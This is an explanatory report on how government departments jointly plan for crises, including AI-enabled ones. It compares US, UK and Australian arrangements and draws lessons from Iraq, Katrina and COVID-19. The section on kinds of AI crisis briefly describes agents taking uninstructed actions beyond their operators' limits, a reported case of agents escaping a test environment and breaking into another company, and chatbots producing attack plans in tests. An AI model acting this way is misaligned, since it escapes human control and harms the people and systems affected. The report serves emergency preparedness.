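# How government departments plan together for AI-enabled crises

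## What is joint crisis planning, and what makes a crisis AI-enabled?

In joint crisis planning, several government departments agree before an emergency how they will handle it together. "Department" here means any ministry or agency of a national government, and American officials call work that crosses departments "interagency". In a large flood, for example, one department forecasts the water, another runs the roads, another commands the soldiers who fill sandbags, and the finance ministry pays. If they wait until the river rises to decide who does what, they lose hours and leave some jobs unassigned.

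In the 2020s researchers began to ask whether governments should plan in the same way for emergencies that involve artificial intelligence. In *AI Emergency Preparedness*, Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) used the title phrase for efforts to predict, detect or prevent time-sensitive emergencies related to AI, and warned that the risks could cut across departmental boundaries. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, recommended contingency plans for AI scenarios and an interagency working group on AI and national security in *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025).

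### Planning, coordination and crisis management

A joint plan is agreed by departments before a crisis and assigns tasks, powers, people and money across several of them. Coordination is looser, because departments inform and consult one another but each keeps its own plan and chain of command. Crisis management is what ministers and officials do once a crisis has begun, when they must choose between courses of action on partial information.

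In the flood, the transport and defence departments coordinate if transport sends defence a list of closed roads. They have a joint plan if they agreed months earlier that defence would supply forty boats within twelve hours of a request, and settled who would pay and whose orders the crews would follow. Crisis management begins when two towns need the same boats and someone has to decide which town gets them.

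A missing plan matters more when departments have less time to respond. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK Cabinet Office's framework for how central government responds to crises, separates "rising tide" crises, which give days, weeks or even months of warning, from "rapid onset" crises, which give little or none. An outbreak of a new disease abroad is a rising tide crisis, and a cyberattack on the health system is a rapid onset one. Departments that have only coordinated can often use the warning time in a rising tide crisis to reach the agreements they lack, but in a rapid onset crisis they have to work with whatever they agreed beforehand.

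Sceptics of planning argue that real emergencies never match the plan, and the US Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) agrees with much of this. In *Developing and Maintaining Emergency Operations Plans* (2021), FEMA tells planners that a plan is not a script, and that the planning process and the relationships it builds matter as much as the text. Ministers also still have to make decisions during the emergency. The Institute for Government, a London think tank, counts clear immediate goals among the most important ingredients of a short-term response, and ministers can settle those goals only when they see what has happened. It is still worth agreeing on the boats in advance, because ministers then only have to choose the town.

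### The parts of a usable plan

According to FEMA's *Guide for All-Hazard Emergency Operations Planning* (1996), a plan sets out who will do what, when, with what resources and by what authority. FEMA's 2021 guide adds assumptions, communications and how to end the response. FEMA wrote both for state and local planners, but national ministries have to answer the same questions.

| Part of the plan | What departments settle | A familiar case |
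|---|---|---|
| Scenario and assumptions | What may happen, and what they will treat as true until events prove otherwise | In a pandemic, neighbouring regions will have no spare equipment to lend |
| Trigger | The event or threshold that puts the plan into effect | A river gauge passes a set height |
| Lead | Which department directs the response | The UK environment department leads the response to a major flood |
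| Tasks | What each of the other departments does | Transport reopens roads, defence lends boats, health moves hospital patients |
| Legal powers | Which law permits each step, and who may use it | A health minister may order quarantine under a named statute |
| People and money | Who staffs the response, and whose budget pays | The finance ministry sets aside a fund for vaccines |
| Communications | Who speaks to the public, and how departments reach one another | One minister announces the daily infection figures |
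| End point | When the response stops, and who takes over | The UK housing and local government ministry takes charge of recovery after the flood |

A wrong assumption can undermine the rest of a plan. In an example from FEMA's guide, a general plan for mutual aid may count on help from neighbours, but a pandemic plan has to allow that the neighbours are ill too and may keep their resources for themselves. During the emergency, officials can check the listed assumptions and see where they must change the plan because one has turned out to be false.

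A trigger can be a single event or a point on a scale. The United States rates cyberattacks on a six-level scale, which Matthews describes in *US's nationwide response plan for 'black' level cyber attack*. It runs from white, an unconfirmed or insignificant incident, to black, an imminent threat to essential infrastructure, the stability of the government or American lives. Departments can attach a different step to each level of such a scale. For example, they could begin sharing staff at orange but call ministers only at red.

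A sensible joint plan can set a low threshold for convening a response and a much higher one for suspending ordinary law. In the UK, the prime minister's office decides whether to start the central response, on the Cabinet Office's advice, even when a threshold in a plan has been met. The Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book* tells officials that when in doubt, it is generally better to activate the response and stand down later. *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers*, published in October 2026 by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues for a stricter test for emergency powers. It says US governors should claim such powers over AI only on objective, verifiable findings, and that an AI company's internal warning should not suffice without independent scrutiny.

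The department that leads the response to an emergency usually also holds the legal powers. Under the appendices to the Cabinet Office's *The Amber Book*, the lead department drafts and implements any emergency regulations, while the Cabinet Office gathers other departments' views. Control of communications can pass to the Cabinet Office as an emergency grows. In the Government Communication Service's *Crisis communications operating model*, the lead department's director of communications takes command for localised flooding, whereas for a terrorist attack the Cabinet Office's director coordinates across government under political direction from the prime minister's office.

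Planners easily overlook how an emergency will end. The COVID-19 pandemic revealed how open-ended governors' powers were in several US states, and in 2021 Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days unless the legislature extends them. The Cato Institute complains that such limits came after governors had already used the powers, when the argument had become partisan.

Outsiders can seldom check whether a government's plans contain all eight parts. According to the UK Government's update on its response to the COVID-19 Inquiry, each catastrophic risk is to have a plan that specifies when the Cabinet Office becomes involved and what role each department has. This framework is public, but when a member of Parliament asked to see the plans, the minister replied that they are internal and operational (Oppong-Asare (2025), in *Emergencies*, a written answer).

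### Five kinds of AI-enabled crisis

An AI-enabled crisis is an emergency that an AI system causes, or makes markedly faster, larger or harder to attribute, and that one department cannot handle alone. Attributing an attack means establishing who was behind it. The definition excludes fraudsters who use a chatbot to write better emails, because fraud is an old crime that the police can deal with. It also excludes an AI model that miscalculates tax refunds, because the tax authority can deal with that itself. Emergency managers' ordinary use of AI and similar tools, of the sort that US health officials discussed in MeriTalk's *Health Officials*, is excluded too, because it changes how a government responds to an emergency rather than the emergency itself.

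Attacks that people carry out with AI are the easiest AI-enabled crises to picture. A criminal group might use AI agents, systems that act on their own to pursue a goal, to break into dozens of electricity companies in one night, which would otherwise take a large, skilled team. In November 2026, Carey (2026) reported in *GAO* that in tests by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, four major chatbots had generated plans for mass-casualty attacks and for attacks on the power grid. An attacker with a written plan would still have most of the hard work to do.

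An AI agent can also act outside its instructions with no attacker involved. For example, an agent with access to a bank's systems might start making payments that nobody authorised. In October 2026, three US agencies (the standards institute NIST, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA) officially named such events "SI control incidents". Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) defines these as incidents in which agents take significant uninstructed actions that compromise the limits their operator has set. "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the US government's term for AI since September 2026.

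"Uninstructed" excludes cases where an outsider plants a hidden command in a web page and the agent obeys it. The agencies count that action as instructed, and the event is closer to an ordinary attack. They also separate control incidents, where the AI is the source of the trouble, from cybersecurity incidents, which are defined by their target, a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026. A control incident can also happen wholly outside computing, for instance when an agent moves physical machinery without permission. Control incidents vary widely in severity, and most would fall far short of the definition of a crisis.

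Stealing a powerful model means stealing its weights, the numbers that training produces and that a thief with enough computing power can run. In one of Wasil and colleagues' three scenarios, a foreign actor steals a model's weights, and they warn that this may badly weaken the government's ability to respond. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy, and the safeguards on its own servers no longer apply. But the theft itself does no immediate damage, so a government that learns of it early may face a rising-tide crisis, with the harm still some weeks away.

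AI in a military or public system can fail without an intruder or an agent exceeding its limits. For example, software that balances a national power grid could misread demand and cut off three regions. Standard cybersecurity guidance doesn't cover such failures well, because a technically secure system can still do harm through wrong outputs or unsafe decisions. NIST is considering a separate part of its incident guidance for misuse, malfunction and unintended actions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*.

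In the last type of crisis, AI speeds up a confrontation between states. For example, two navies might shadow each other in a strait, each with software that recommends a response within seconds, and each commander might fear that the other will act on its recommendation first. The nearest case in the planning literature is in the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Building AI Surge Capacity*, which lists failures of deployed defence systems that trigger unintended military escalation among seven plausible crises of the next two to five years. This is a scenario, and there is less evidence for it than for attacks or control incidents.

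In the first hours, officials may not know which of these they face. If the power goes out in three regions, the cause could be a criminal, an AI agent or a bad forecast, and the logs needed to identify it may belong to a private company. Participants in a NIST workshop also warned that automated attacks and agent failures may unfold faster than people can react. This is a problem for any plan that picks its lead department by cause. FEMA generally advises planning for effects that several hazards share, such as the loss of power, and adding an annex for anything specific to one hazard. Under this approach, much of an AI plan would be an ordinary plan for blackouts or bank failures, with an annex covering tasks such as getting evidence from the company and shutting agents down.

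It is fair to object that governments have better uses for their planners than crises that are still mostly hypothetical. Wasil and colleagues defend their scenarios only as plausible, and admit that researchers dispute the assumptions behind them, such as that AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do AI research. But plausibility rules out few scenarios and doesn't help planners rank the rest. CNAS argues more convincingly that although policy cannot rest on speculative fears alone, protective measures take time to develop, so a government that waits for full evidence will start too late. A contingency plan also restricts nobody until its trigger is met, which is a reason to require less proof for a plan than for a law.

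### One stolen model, four departments

Suppose an AI company tells the government on a Friday evening that someone has copied the weights of its most capable model to servers in a third country. Intelligence officers suspect a foreign state but are not sure, and four departments now have decisions to make.

- The interior department, which in most countries oversees the police and domestic security (in the United States this work falls mainly to Homeland Security and Justice), must decide whether to arrest a suspected insider at once or to keep watching in the hope of finding further copies.
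- The finance department must decide whether to freeze the assets of firms that seem to have helped, and whether to warn the banks that a hostile state may hold a tool for finding flaws in their systems.
- The foreign department must decide whether to accuse the suspected state, and whether to ask the third country to seize the servers.
- The defence department must decide whether to disable the servers with a cyber operation of its own, and whether its forces should stop using the same model.

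Each of these choices affects the others. An arrest shows the thief that the government knows, and he may make more copies before anyone has disabled the first. A cyber operation might stop him, but it could destroy the evidence that the police need for a prosecution, that the finance department needs to justify a freeze and that diplomats need to persuade allies. It might also offend the country whose help the foreign department is requesting. Warning the banks reveals the secret to hundreds of people, so the press may name the suspected state before ministers have decided whether to do so. Waiting is also risky, because the thief can use the model all weekend.

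If the four departments only coordinate, each will tell the others what it intends, but the finance department may still warn the banks at nine o'clock because its own plan requires a prompt warning. A joint plan can set the order of steps, even though it cannot establish who stole the model. Under the plan, the foreign department gets six hours to obtain the third country's help, investigators copy the evidence before the defence department touches the servers, and the finance department warns the banks as the operation begins. The plan can also name the person who decides if the six hours run out and the departments still disagree.

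## How do governments bring several departments into one plan?

Four departments would have to agree on the plan for a stolen model before any theft, when their officials have more pressing work. Someone has to ask for the plan and draft it, and someone senior has to approve it over the objections of whichever department loses the most under it. Governments can give this work to a central committee with a small staff, to one lead department, or to a standing joint body, a permanent organisation in which people from several departments work under one head. In practice they mix these designs, but the committee is easiest to see in the United States and the lead department in the United Kingdom.

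### A central committee: the US National Security Council

The National Security Act of 1947 established the US National Security Council (NSC) to advise the president on integrating domestic, foreign and military policy. The council is a committee of senior ministers with its own staff. By law, its members include the secretaries of state, the treasury and defence, and the president can add others. Presidents rearrange the committees beneath it by memorandum, so any description of them can become outdated. The hierarchy of committees below comes from the White House's *Organization of the National Security Council and Subcommittees* (2025), which Donald Trump issued on 20 January 2025 and which revoked the arrangement of February 2021.

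Suppose the national security advisor, who runs the system for the president, had wanted a plan for stolen AI models under those rules.

1. The advisor directs that a policy coordination committee take up the subject. A member of the NSC staff chairs it, and the departments mostly send assistant secretaries, the officials who run a bureau or a policy area. The chair can set up a working group to do the drafting.
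2. The Deputies Committee, which brings together the departments' second-ranking officials, checks that the draft has had proper analysis and is ready for decision. It can settle some matters itself.
3. The Principals Committee, where the secretaries themselves sit, votes. It has a consensus if every voting member present either backs the same option or formally abstains.
4. If a member formally refuses to concur, the plan goes to the full council, with the president in the chair.

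The principals also vote separately on whether the matter needs to go to the president, and any member who thinks it does can send it there.

Attendance depends partly on how the advisor classifies the problem. The secretary of homeland security is a member only when the council meets as the Homeland Security Council, the form it takes for domestic threats. A model stolen by a foreign state and used against American banks falls under both forms. The advisor can invite any senior official to any meeting, but a department attending as a guest doesn't have a member's right to propose agenda items.

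The NSC staff control much of this process but have little control over the departments themselves. They chair the lowest committees, prepare the papers, record the decisions and monitor whether departments carry them out. They may also propose options that no department has raised. But the memorandum gives them no power to command a department's people or spend its money. An NSC official who wants the Treasury to delay its warning to the banks by six hours has to persuade the Treasury or get the president to order the delay.

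The design's weakness comes from seeking consensus. Few officials want to take a dispute about the timing of a bank warning to the president, so they look for wording that everyone can accept. If the defence department wants to disable the thief's servers immediately and the justice department wants to copy the evidence first, both can sign a promise to coordinate closely on timing. Every department then supports the plan, even though it fails to decide which action comes first.

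The 2025 rules offer some protection. The executive secretary, who heads the NSC staff, must record both what the principals decided and what they left undecided, and a voting member has three business days to dispute the record. The staff must also report the departments' differences to the president accurately. These rules work better for disagreements that people state openly than for those the drafters have already hidden in the wording.

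The White House defends the committee by arguing that threats often don't fit the categories single departments were built for, and that adversaries exploit this. Each secretary can still decide whatever a statute assigns to him or her, which makes the design easy for departments to accept. The design also helps with AI, because a committee can start on a new subject before anyone has settled which department is responsible for it.

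### A lead department: the United Kingdom

The UK names a lead government department in advance for each kind of emergency, usually the one with everyday policy responsibility for the subject. The Treasury, for example, is responsible for financial services policy, so it also leads if something disrupts critical financial services. The lead department handles risk assessment and planning as well as the response, so it writes the plan that it would have to carry out.

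A British plan for a stolen AI model would therefore begin with whichever department owned that risk on the Cabinet Office's list. Its officials would work out which other departments the theft could affect, propose a role for each and negotiate. If the risk counted as catastrophic, the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the running of government, would sponsor the planning jointly with them. In its response to the first report of the COVID-19 public inquiry, the UK government (2025) said its plans for catastrophic risks also settle who may take which decisions and what data the crisis response will need. Officials can take problems they cannot resolve to the National Security Council (Resilience), a committee of ministers set up in July 2024.

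During an emergency, the lead department runs the national response until the crisis becomes too large for it to manage. The prime minister can then move the response to COBR (Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), which refers to both the crisis facilities and the committee of ministers that meets there. According to the Cabinet Office, officials normally meet first to identify what ministers will have to decide. COBR has no fixed membership, but those who attend should have the authority to commit their department's resources at short notice. Ministers' decisions there bind the whole government. The prime minister or the lead department's minister often chairs the meeting, and either must set departmental priorities aside when doing so.

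COBR can settle disputes between departments, which the lead department can't do on its own. Under the Cabinet Office's rules, the lead department's secretary of state answers to Parliament for the collective central response. Every other secretary of state still answers to Parliament for their own sector, and Parliament votes each department its own money. So the lead minister has to account for colleagues' work without being able to command them or spend their budgets. If the Treasury led the response to the stolen model and asked the defence secretary to delay a cyber operation, the defence secretary could refuse. The Treasury would then have to ask the Cabinet Office to broker a solution, or take the dispute to COBR or the prime minister. In a rapid onset crisis, that might use up most of the six hours.

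The COVID-19 pandemic put this arrangement under more strain than any other recent emergency. The health department led the early response, according to Civil Service World's *Ministers sidestep ‘most important’ recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report*, but the virus soon closed schools and businesses that other departments oversaw. In its first report, in July 2024, the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended that the government abolish the lead department model for whole-system emergencies, those that affect every part of government and society, and make the Cabinet Office lead the preparations. Baroness Hallett, the inquiry's chair, made the case again in the inquiry's *Letter from the Chair to the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster* (2025). She called the evidence overwhelming and wrote that a lead department other than the Cabinet Office had only limited means of directing work across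 the rest of government.

The UK government kept the lead-department model. It argued that the model gives a clear line of accountability, and that the department which deals with a subject every day understands it best and has the best relationships with the people involved. It promised the Cabinet Office a greater role in catastrophic risks, alongside the lead department. Hallett replied in March 2025 that it was not clear what this role would entail, and complained of "opaque language that conceals a lack of concrete action". Her complaint suggests that vague text can also come from bodies that don't decide by committee vote.

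The Cabinet Office gave part of an answer the following month, when it published its new rules in *The Amber Book*. The Cabinet Office now takes a leadership role in the response to a whole-system crisis. By default, two ministerial committees, one for strategy and one for operations, handle the long phase after the first shock, following the model Boris Johnson's government adopted during the pandemic. The UK government later reported that the Cabinet Office had worked with other departments on operational plans for particular whole-system emergencies, including pandemics.

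The two sides ended up fairly close on the response but still differ on preparation, where Hallett has the stronger argument. The government's case is about expertise, and the health department does know more about viruses than the Cabinet Office does. But knowing the cause of an emergency gives a department no authority to find out whether schools or banks are ready for its effects. The Cabinet Office can press other departments on that in the prime minister's name. Shared sponsorship lets it do so, though each sponsor may assume that the other has checked.

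Governments that choose the lead department by the kind of emergency need a fallback for unclear cases. *The Amber Book* gives the example of a fuel shortage that turns into public disorder. In such cases, the Cabinet Office advises the prime minister's office on which department should lead, and coordinates the response itself until one is chosen.

### A standing joint body

In a standing joint body, staff from several departments share an office and a boss instead of meeting as delegates. The usual American example is JIATF-South, a task force against drug smuggling. A request for a plan goes to the head of the body, who hands it to staff from the departments concerned. They already have their clearances and know one another's rules, so they can begin drafting the same day. The head can approve whatever the parent departments have delegated, but everything else has to go back to those departments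 for agreement. Whether the body is faster than a committee therefore depends largely on how much they delegate.

Samuel (2026), in *Transforming in Contact*, proposed such a body for crises in which false information spreads quickly, such as a foreign disinformation campaign or a cyber incident at an embassy. It would be a permanent information cell with members from the State Department, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the defence department), Homeland Security, the aid agency USAID and the intelligence services. The cell would work from pre-approved playbooks with assigned roles, legal checklists and standards for attributing an attack. Samuel also wants agencies to write down in advance which operations need the agreement of the State Department or the White House, how quickly each must answer, and who decides if they can't fully agree in time. This is meant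 to solve the problem of delegation, and departments could copy it without creating a new body.

Samuel argues for a permanent cell on grounds of speed. Agencies that make overlapping decisions with different tools and patchy information risk deadlock in a joint crisis, Samuel argues, while a cell whose members work together every day can clear a message or spot a clash quickly. Samuel bases this on reasoning and reports no trial of such a cell. Hallett wanted a permanent body for different reasons. She concluded that British preparations had failed in large part because no single, permanent body gave governments independent strategic advice and assessed how ready the whole country was. The statutory body she recommended would advise and assess but would not run anything, so the lead department would still have the same difficulty with departments of equal rank.

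Joint bodies have trouble with their parent departments. Officials on loan still depend on their home department for promotion, and that department would rather keep its best people. After two or three years, a parent department may have a new minister who has never visited the joint office and doesn't feel bound by what the previous minister delegated. The joint body can keep producing good plans that nobody in the parent departments has read. A parent department can also be absorbed into another. The State Department took over USAID's remaining programmes in July 2025, so one of the five members of Samuel's cell was no longer a separate partner when the proposal appeared.

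### Australia's mixture

Australia combines elements of all three designs in the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Australian Government Crisis Management Framework (AGCMF)*. For each identified hazard, the framework names a lead minister, a coordinating agency and a senior official in that agency. The agency must keep a national plan for the hazard, exercise it, and maintain a trained workforce with security clearances. This is the lead department rule with more explicit duties. Under the Department of Home Affairs' *Australian Cyber Response Plan*, the lead minister for cyber incidents is the minister for cyber security, and the coordinating agency is the National Office of Cyber Security within Home Affairs.

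The framework sorts crises into four tiers by severity and complexity. The coordinating agency supports the response at Tier 1 and coordinates it at Tiers 2 and 3. At Tier 4, which covers extreme to catastrophic crises, the prime minister becomes lead minister but can delegate the role, and the National Emergency Management Agency (NEMA) takes over coordination. NEMA is a permanent agency that runs the national situation room, where other departments can post liaison officers. It also coordinates any crisis that is novel or not on the list, until officials agree on a more suitable agency. At Tier 3, an agency can ask NEMA to take over if it shows that the crisis is beyond its own capacity. The prime minister's department can also change the coordinating agency after consulting senior officials.

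Under the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Decision making and coordination mechanisms*, NEMA chairs a National Coordination Mechanism for senior officials, which reports to the National Security Committee of Cabinet and can include state governments, companies and charities. For international crises below Tier 4, the foreign ministry chairs an emergency task force instead. The theft of an AI model in Sydney could trigger both forums if the model were copied to servers abroad. The two chairs would then have to agree, in consultation with the prime minister's department, which forum was senior. They would not need to do this at Tier 4, where the task force reports to NEMA's forum.

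Australia's arrangement handles unforeseen crises well because there is always a default coordinator. The Strategist's *Coordinating Australia’s response to natural disasters and national crises* (2023) defends the National Coordination Mechanism because it brings in companies and charities, whereas earlier frameworks concentrated on planning within government. This is useful for AI crises because a company may hold much of the evidence.

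But even at the top tier, ministers and senior officials keep their statutory powers, and agencies still report to their own ministers. The cyber coordinator has no coercive powers, as The Strategist's *Firebreaks for the digital age* explains, so companies cooperate voluntarily. To encourage them, the Cyber Security Act 2024 bars other agencies from using volunteered information for regulation or enforcement. A joint plan would have to allow for this, because the police might be unable to use evidence that reaches the coordinator first. The framework is also not meant for crises that governments manage mainly through policy, including financial and economic ones. If the stolen model caused a run on the banks, Australian officials would probably need different arrangements for that part of the crisis.

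### Why defence ministries dominate joint planning

In all these designs, the defence ministry often writes the first draft because it has people whose job is planning. Armed forces teach planning as a professional skill. The US military's published joint planning process has seven steps, in which officers receive the task, analyse the mission, develop several courses of action, wargame them, compare them, get one approved and turn it into orders. Diplomats and finance officials may be just as able, but they have seldom had comparable training and may never have seen the method before the first interagency meeting.

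Defence ministries also have people to spare for planning. An army needs enough officers for a war, and in peacetime many of them can train and write plans. A foreign ministry or a treasury hires for its daily work, so lending an official to a planning group leaves a post unfilled.

Departments can differ greatly in size. Robert Gates, then the US defence secretary, gave the best-known comparison in a lecture at Kansas State University in November 2007. He said the State Department had about 6,600 professional foreign service officers, fewer people than it takes to man one aircraft carrier strike group. He put the defence budget, excluding the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, at nearly half a trillion dollars, and the request for foreign affairs at $36 billion. These figures are old, count diplomats and sailors rather than planners, and omit the State Department's civil servants and local employees,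 but no plausible correction would close the gap. Gates's complaint carries more weight because the imbalance favoured his own department.

The imbalance affects what goes into a plan because the department that brings the draft has already chosen the assumptions and options, and the others spend the meeting amending them. A defence draft on the stolen model would probably treat disabling the servers as the main action and the request to the third country as a preliminary step. A foreign ministry might make the request the main action, but only if it had someone free to write its own draft.

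Australia has tried to give civilian departments some of the planning resources the military has. The September 2024 edition of the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's framework sets out a planning method, Crisis Appreciation and Strategic Planning, for federal and state officials. NEMA can also assemble a crisis coordination team from several agencies that plans by this method. Each coordinating agency must keep a group of trained, security-cleared staff to call on when it needs more people, and any agency can draw on a reserve from across the public service. The UK has focused mainly on training, and its government describes its cross-government crisis management programme as already one of the largest in the world.

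Training and a common method are fairly cheap, but spare staff are harder to provide. Australia's reserve consists of public servants with other jobs, and their own departments may need them most in the same week that the reserve does. This reserve is better suited to answering telephones during a flood than to writing a plan a year before one, because planning takes months of steady work and, without an emergency, staff are not released from their usual duties.

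## What happened when departments planned separately?

Official inquiries have studied three emergencies for which departments had largely prepared separately: the occupation of Iraq in 2003, Hurricane Katrina in 2005 and the COVID-19 pandemic. Officials did make plans. Several groups in Washington planned for postwar Iraq at the same time, in secret and on contradictory assumptions, and the United States had a 600-page joint plan when Katrina struck. The three cases therefore help test the common objection that bad decisions did the damage and that no reorganisation would have prevented those decisions.

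### Iraq: Washington's separate plans

The fullest official account of the American side is *Hard Lessons* (2009), by the Special Inspector General for Iraq Reconstruction (SIGIR), the auditor who oversaw about $50 billion of American spending on rebuilding the country. The report traces the trouble to a disagreement that began in late 2001. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary, expected to hand power quickly to an Iraqi authority and bring the troops home within months. State Department officials expected a commitment of years, and Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told President George W. Bush that Iraq would shatter like a crystal glass. Each department planned on its own assumption, and they still disagreed when the invasion began.

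| Date | Civilian departments | Pentagon and armed forces |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2001 | No part in the planning | Planners revise the war plan and assume a quick handover |
| Early 2002 | The State Department starts the Future of Iraq Project, a study with Iraqi exiles | Work continues, mainly on combat |
| August to October 2002 | Groups under the National Security Council plan for refugees, food and repairs | A new Office of Special Plans writes its own papers on postwar Iraq |
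| December 2002 | USAID finishes its outline for reconstruction | The Joint Staff, which serves the senior military chiefs, creates a postwar task force |
| 20 January 2003 | The council's groups lose control of postwar planning | Bush creates a postwar office inside the Pentagon |
| 21–22 February 2003 | Officials from both sides rehearse together for the first time | The same meeting |
| 20 March 2003 | War begins | War begins |

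Nobody below the president had the authority to combine this work, and secrecy kept the groups from doing it themselves. The White House was still negotiating at the United Nations and feared that visible preparations for an occupation would undercut its diplomacy. In October 2002 Rumsfeld ordered his staff to set up a postwar office, but cancelled it within days for that reason. General George Casey, who later commanded the forces in Iraq, thought the government had also lost two months fighting over who would be in charge.

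The office finally opened 56 days before the war, under Jay Garner, a retired general who had run a relief operation in northern Iraq in 1991. He had no staff, desk or telephone. His job was to carry out plans that the departments had supposedly made, but he found no master plan and had to learn by word of mouth what each department was doing. One of his aides came across the Office of Special Plans by chance just before the invasion. Garner learned of the State Department's year-long study only at the February rehearsal, where he noticed a man asking good questions who turned out to be the study's director, Thomas Warrick. Garner hired Warrick on the spot, but Rumsfeld had Warrick removed a few weeks later.

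Military planning was no better organised. The Joint Staff had meant its task force to run postwar Iraq, so the task force's role overlapped with that of Garner's office from the start. Central Command, the headquarters in charge of the war, welcomed neither of them. The general who led the task force got his first writing pads from the display tables at a trade show. When Powell told Bush that he had authorised two chains of command, Bush denied it, but then checked and found that Powell was right.

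Bush had put the Pentagon in charge of everything to avoid such a split, which had troubled earlier missions in Bosnia and Kosovo. This in effect made it the lead department, but he made the change only two months before the war, and did so by sidelining the committees that already connected the other departments. USAID's leaders were stunned that the officials they had worked with since September had lost their role within a day.

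The State Department's study predicted political violence and described the decay of the electricity and water systems, and Garner could have used that knowledge in January. But SIGIR found that the study's reports did not add up to a plan that anyone could carry out. They ran to more than 1,000 pages of uneven quality, and many of the study's groups were still meeting in 2003. Warrick briefed the National Security Council's steering group shortly before the invasion without raising any issue for decision, and Powell and his deputy did not use the study to support their own warnings. The Foreign Service Journal (2004) was less critical of the State Department. It roughly followed the popular account, in which the department had the right answers and the Pentagon threw them away, and added that Garner had to start more or less from scratch.

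The quick handover failed almost at once. Looters stripped the ministries that were meant to keep running, and electricity production fell from 4,075 megawatts before the invasion to 711 after it. Before the war, Rumsfeld had told Garner that he was "sadly mistaken" if he expected to spend a billion American dollars, but Congress appropriated nearly fifty times that over the next five years. More than 100,000 Iraqis, almost 4,500 American personnel and 179 British troops had died by the time Britain withdrew its combat forces in 2009, according to MPR News' *Iraq inquiry chief* (2016). Those deaths are from the whole war, and nobody can say what share of them better planning would have prevented.

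### Iraq: the British departments

The UK had a similar problem in Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry (2016), chaired by the retired civil servant John Chilcot, found that British planners had assumed the United States would write a workable postwar plan and the United Nations would soon take over running the country. The UK therefore expected to cut its forces to a medium-sized contribution within four months of the invasion.

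Four departments had a stake in postwar Iraq: the Foreign Office, the Ministry of Defence, the Treasury and the Department for International Development. An official group created in September 2002 and a planning unit created in February 2003 helped them coordinate, but neither had the authority to make them produce a single plan. The development department did not share important material from its reviews of northern and southern Iraq. The defence ministry's strategy papers, one of which called the postwar phase "strategically decisive", did not routinely reach everyone who needed them. Until April 2003, three ministers shared responsibility for postwar planning, and none had sole responsibility for it.

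The clearest effect was that risks could go unaddressed even after officials had spotted them. In March 2003, defence officials, the Chief of Joint Operations and Treasury officials each raised the need to prepare for the worst case in Iraq. The Iraq Inquiry found no evidence that any department or individual took responsibility for doing so.

British troops entered Basra on the night of 6 April with no instructions on how to deal with looting, though intelligence staff had warned of lawlessness. One brigade commander told the inquiry he had concluded that looting would stop when there was nothing left to take. The inquiry held the Chief of the Defence Staff and the Chief of Joint Operations responsible for the lack of instructions, although people often cite the episode as a failure of coordination between departments. Both men worked in defence, and the Chief of Joint Operations had pointed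 out the problem himself. The defence ministry could have fixed it alone, though a joint plan might have exposed it earlier.

### Hurricane Katrina: a joint plan and two military commands

Hurricane Katrina struck the American Gulf Coast on 29 August 2005, and the flood defences of New Orleans failed. The storm killed more than 1,300 people, according to VOA News' *Bush Says Katrina Lessons Learned* (2006). Unlike the planners for Iraq, federal officials had a single document, the National Response Plan, which was supposed to coordinate every federal department and connect them with states, cities and companies. The White House conceded in a summary of its own review, *The Federal Response To Hurricane Katrina* (2007), that this plan and others had fallen short.

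Part of the difficulty was how the plan was triggered. The secretary of homeland security did not declare an "incident of national significance", the plan's formal category for such a disaster, until 30 August, the day after the storm arrived. He never invoked the annex for catastrophes, which would have let departments send help before the states asked for it. Investigators for the House of Representatives criticised both choices in *A Failure of Initiative*, which WUTC's *White House Report* (2006) describes as scathing.

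The soldiers also answered to different people, with National Guard troops serving under state governors and active-duty troops under the president. Active-duty troops generally had to wait for a civilian agency to request them. Bush proposed putting both forces in Louisiana under one officer, but Governor Kathleen Blanco refused. The White House review concluded that the two forces had operated under separate commands and had not coordinated their operations. House investigators found that poor integration had hampered the military response. Meanwhile, thousands of people waited for days at the city's stadium and convention centre for food, water and buses.

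*Katrina's lessons*, from Relias Media, quotes the White House's list of four critical flaws in national preparedness: unclear command, weak processes for managing the national response as a whole, poor regional planning, and officials' poor knowledge of the plans themselves. Even if departments have agreed on a plan at headquarters, it is little use to an official in a flooded city who has never practised it.

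The review did not settle who would be in command either. David Heyman, who directed a homeland security programme at a Washington think tank, told the Los Angeles Times (*White House Reports Lessons From Katrina*) that it was still unclear when the military would be in charge and when Homeland Security would.

Katrina is an imperfect test of planning between national departments, because much of the friction was between the federal government and the states. A different command structure could not have kept the flood defences standing, but it could have affected how long survivors waited for help. The White House and its critics in Congress largely agreed on this second point.

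### COVID-19: many bodies and the wrong disease

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry concluded in its first report that the UK had been ill prepared for a pandemic, although in 2019 experts at home and abroad widely believed it was among the best-prepared countries. The inquiry's chair, Baroness Hallett, called the emergency planning system labyrinthine. Committees, agencies and departments had overlapping duties, and it was hard to tell who was responsible for what.

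The government's only pandemic strategy was written in 2011 for influenza. Planners assumed that a new flu virus would spread whatever anyone did, so they concentrated on treating the sick and managing the dead, and gave little thought to stopping the spread. When the coronavirus reached the UK in January 2020, the country had no system for large-scale testing and contact tracing. It was the first real pandemic since the strategy was written, and the government effectively abandoned the strategy. Ministers soon turned to a national lockdown, which planners had never properly examined.

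Britain had joint bodies for this work. A ministerial subcommittee of the National Security Council dealt with threats and hazards, but it last met in 2017 and the government abolished it in 2019. The Cabinet Office and the health department ran a board to improve readiness for pandemic flu. Its work stalled when the government moved officials to prepare for leaving the European Union without a deal. The inquiry also found that officials had failed to act on many of the lessons of earlier pandemic exercises.

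By the end of 2023, the UK had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving COVID-19. Hallett said only that better preparation might have prevented some of the human harm and financial cost. Her caution is justified because the first report covers preparedness, and many of the deaths also depended on ministers' decisions during the pandemic.

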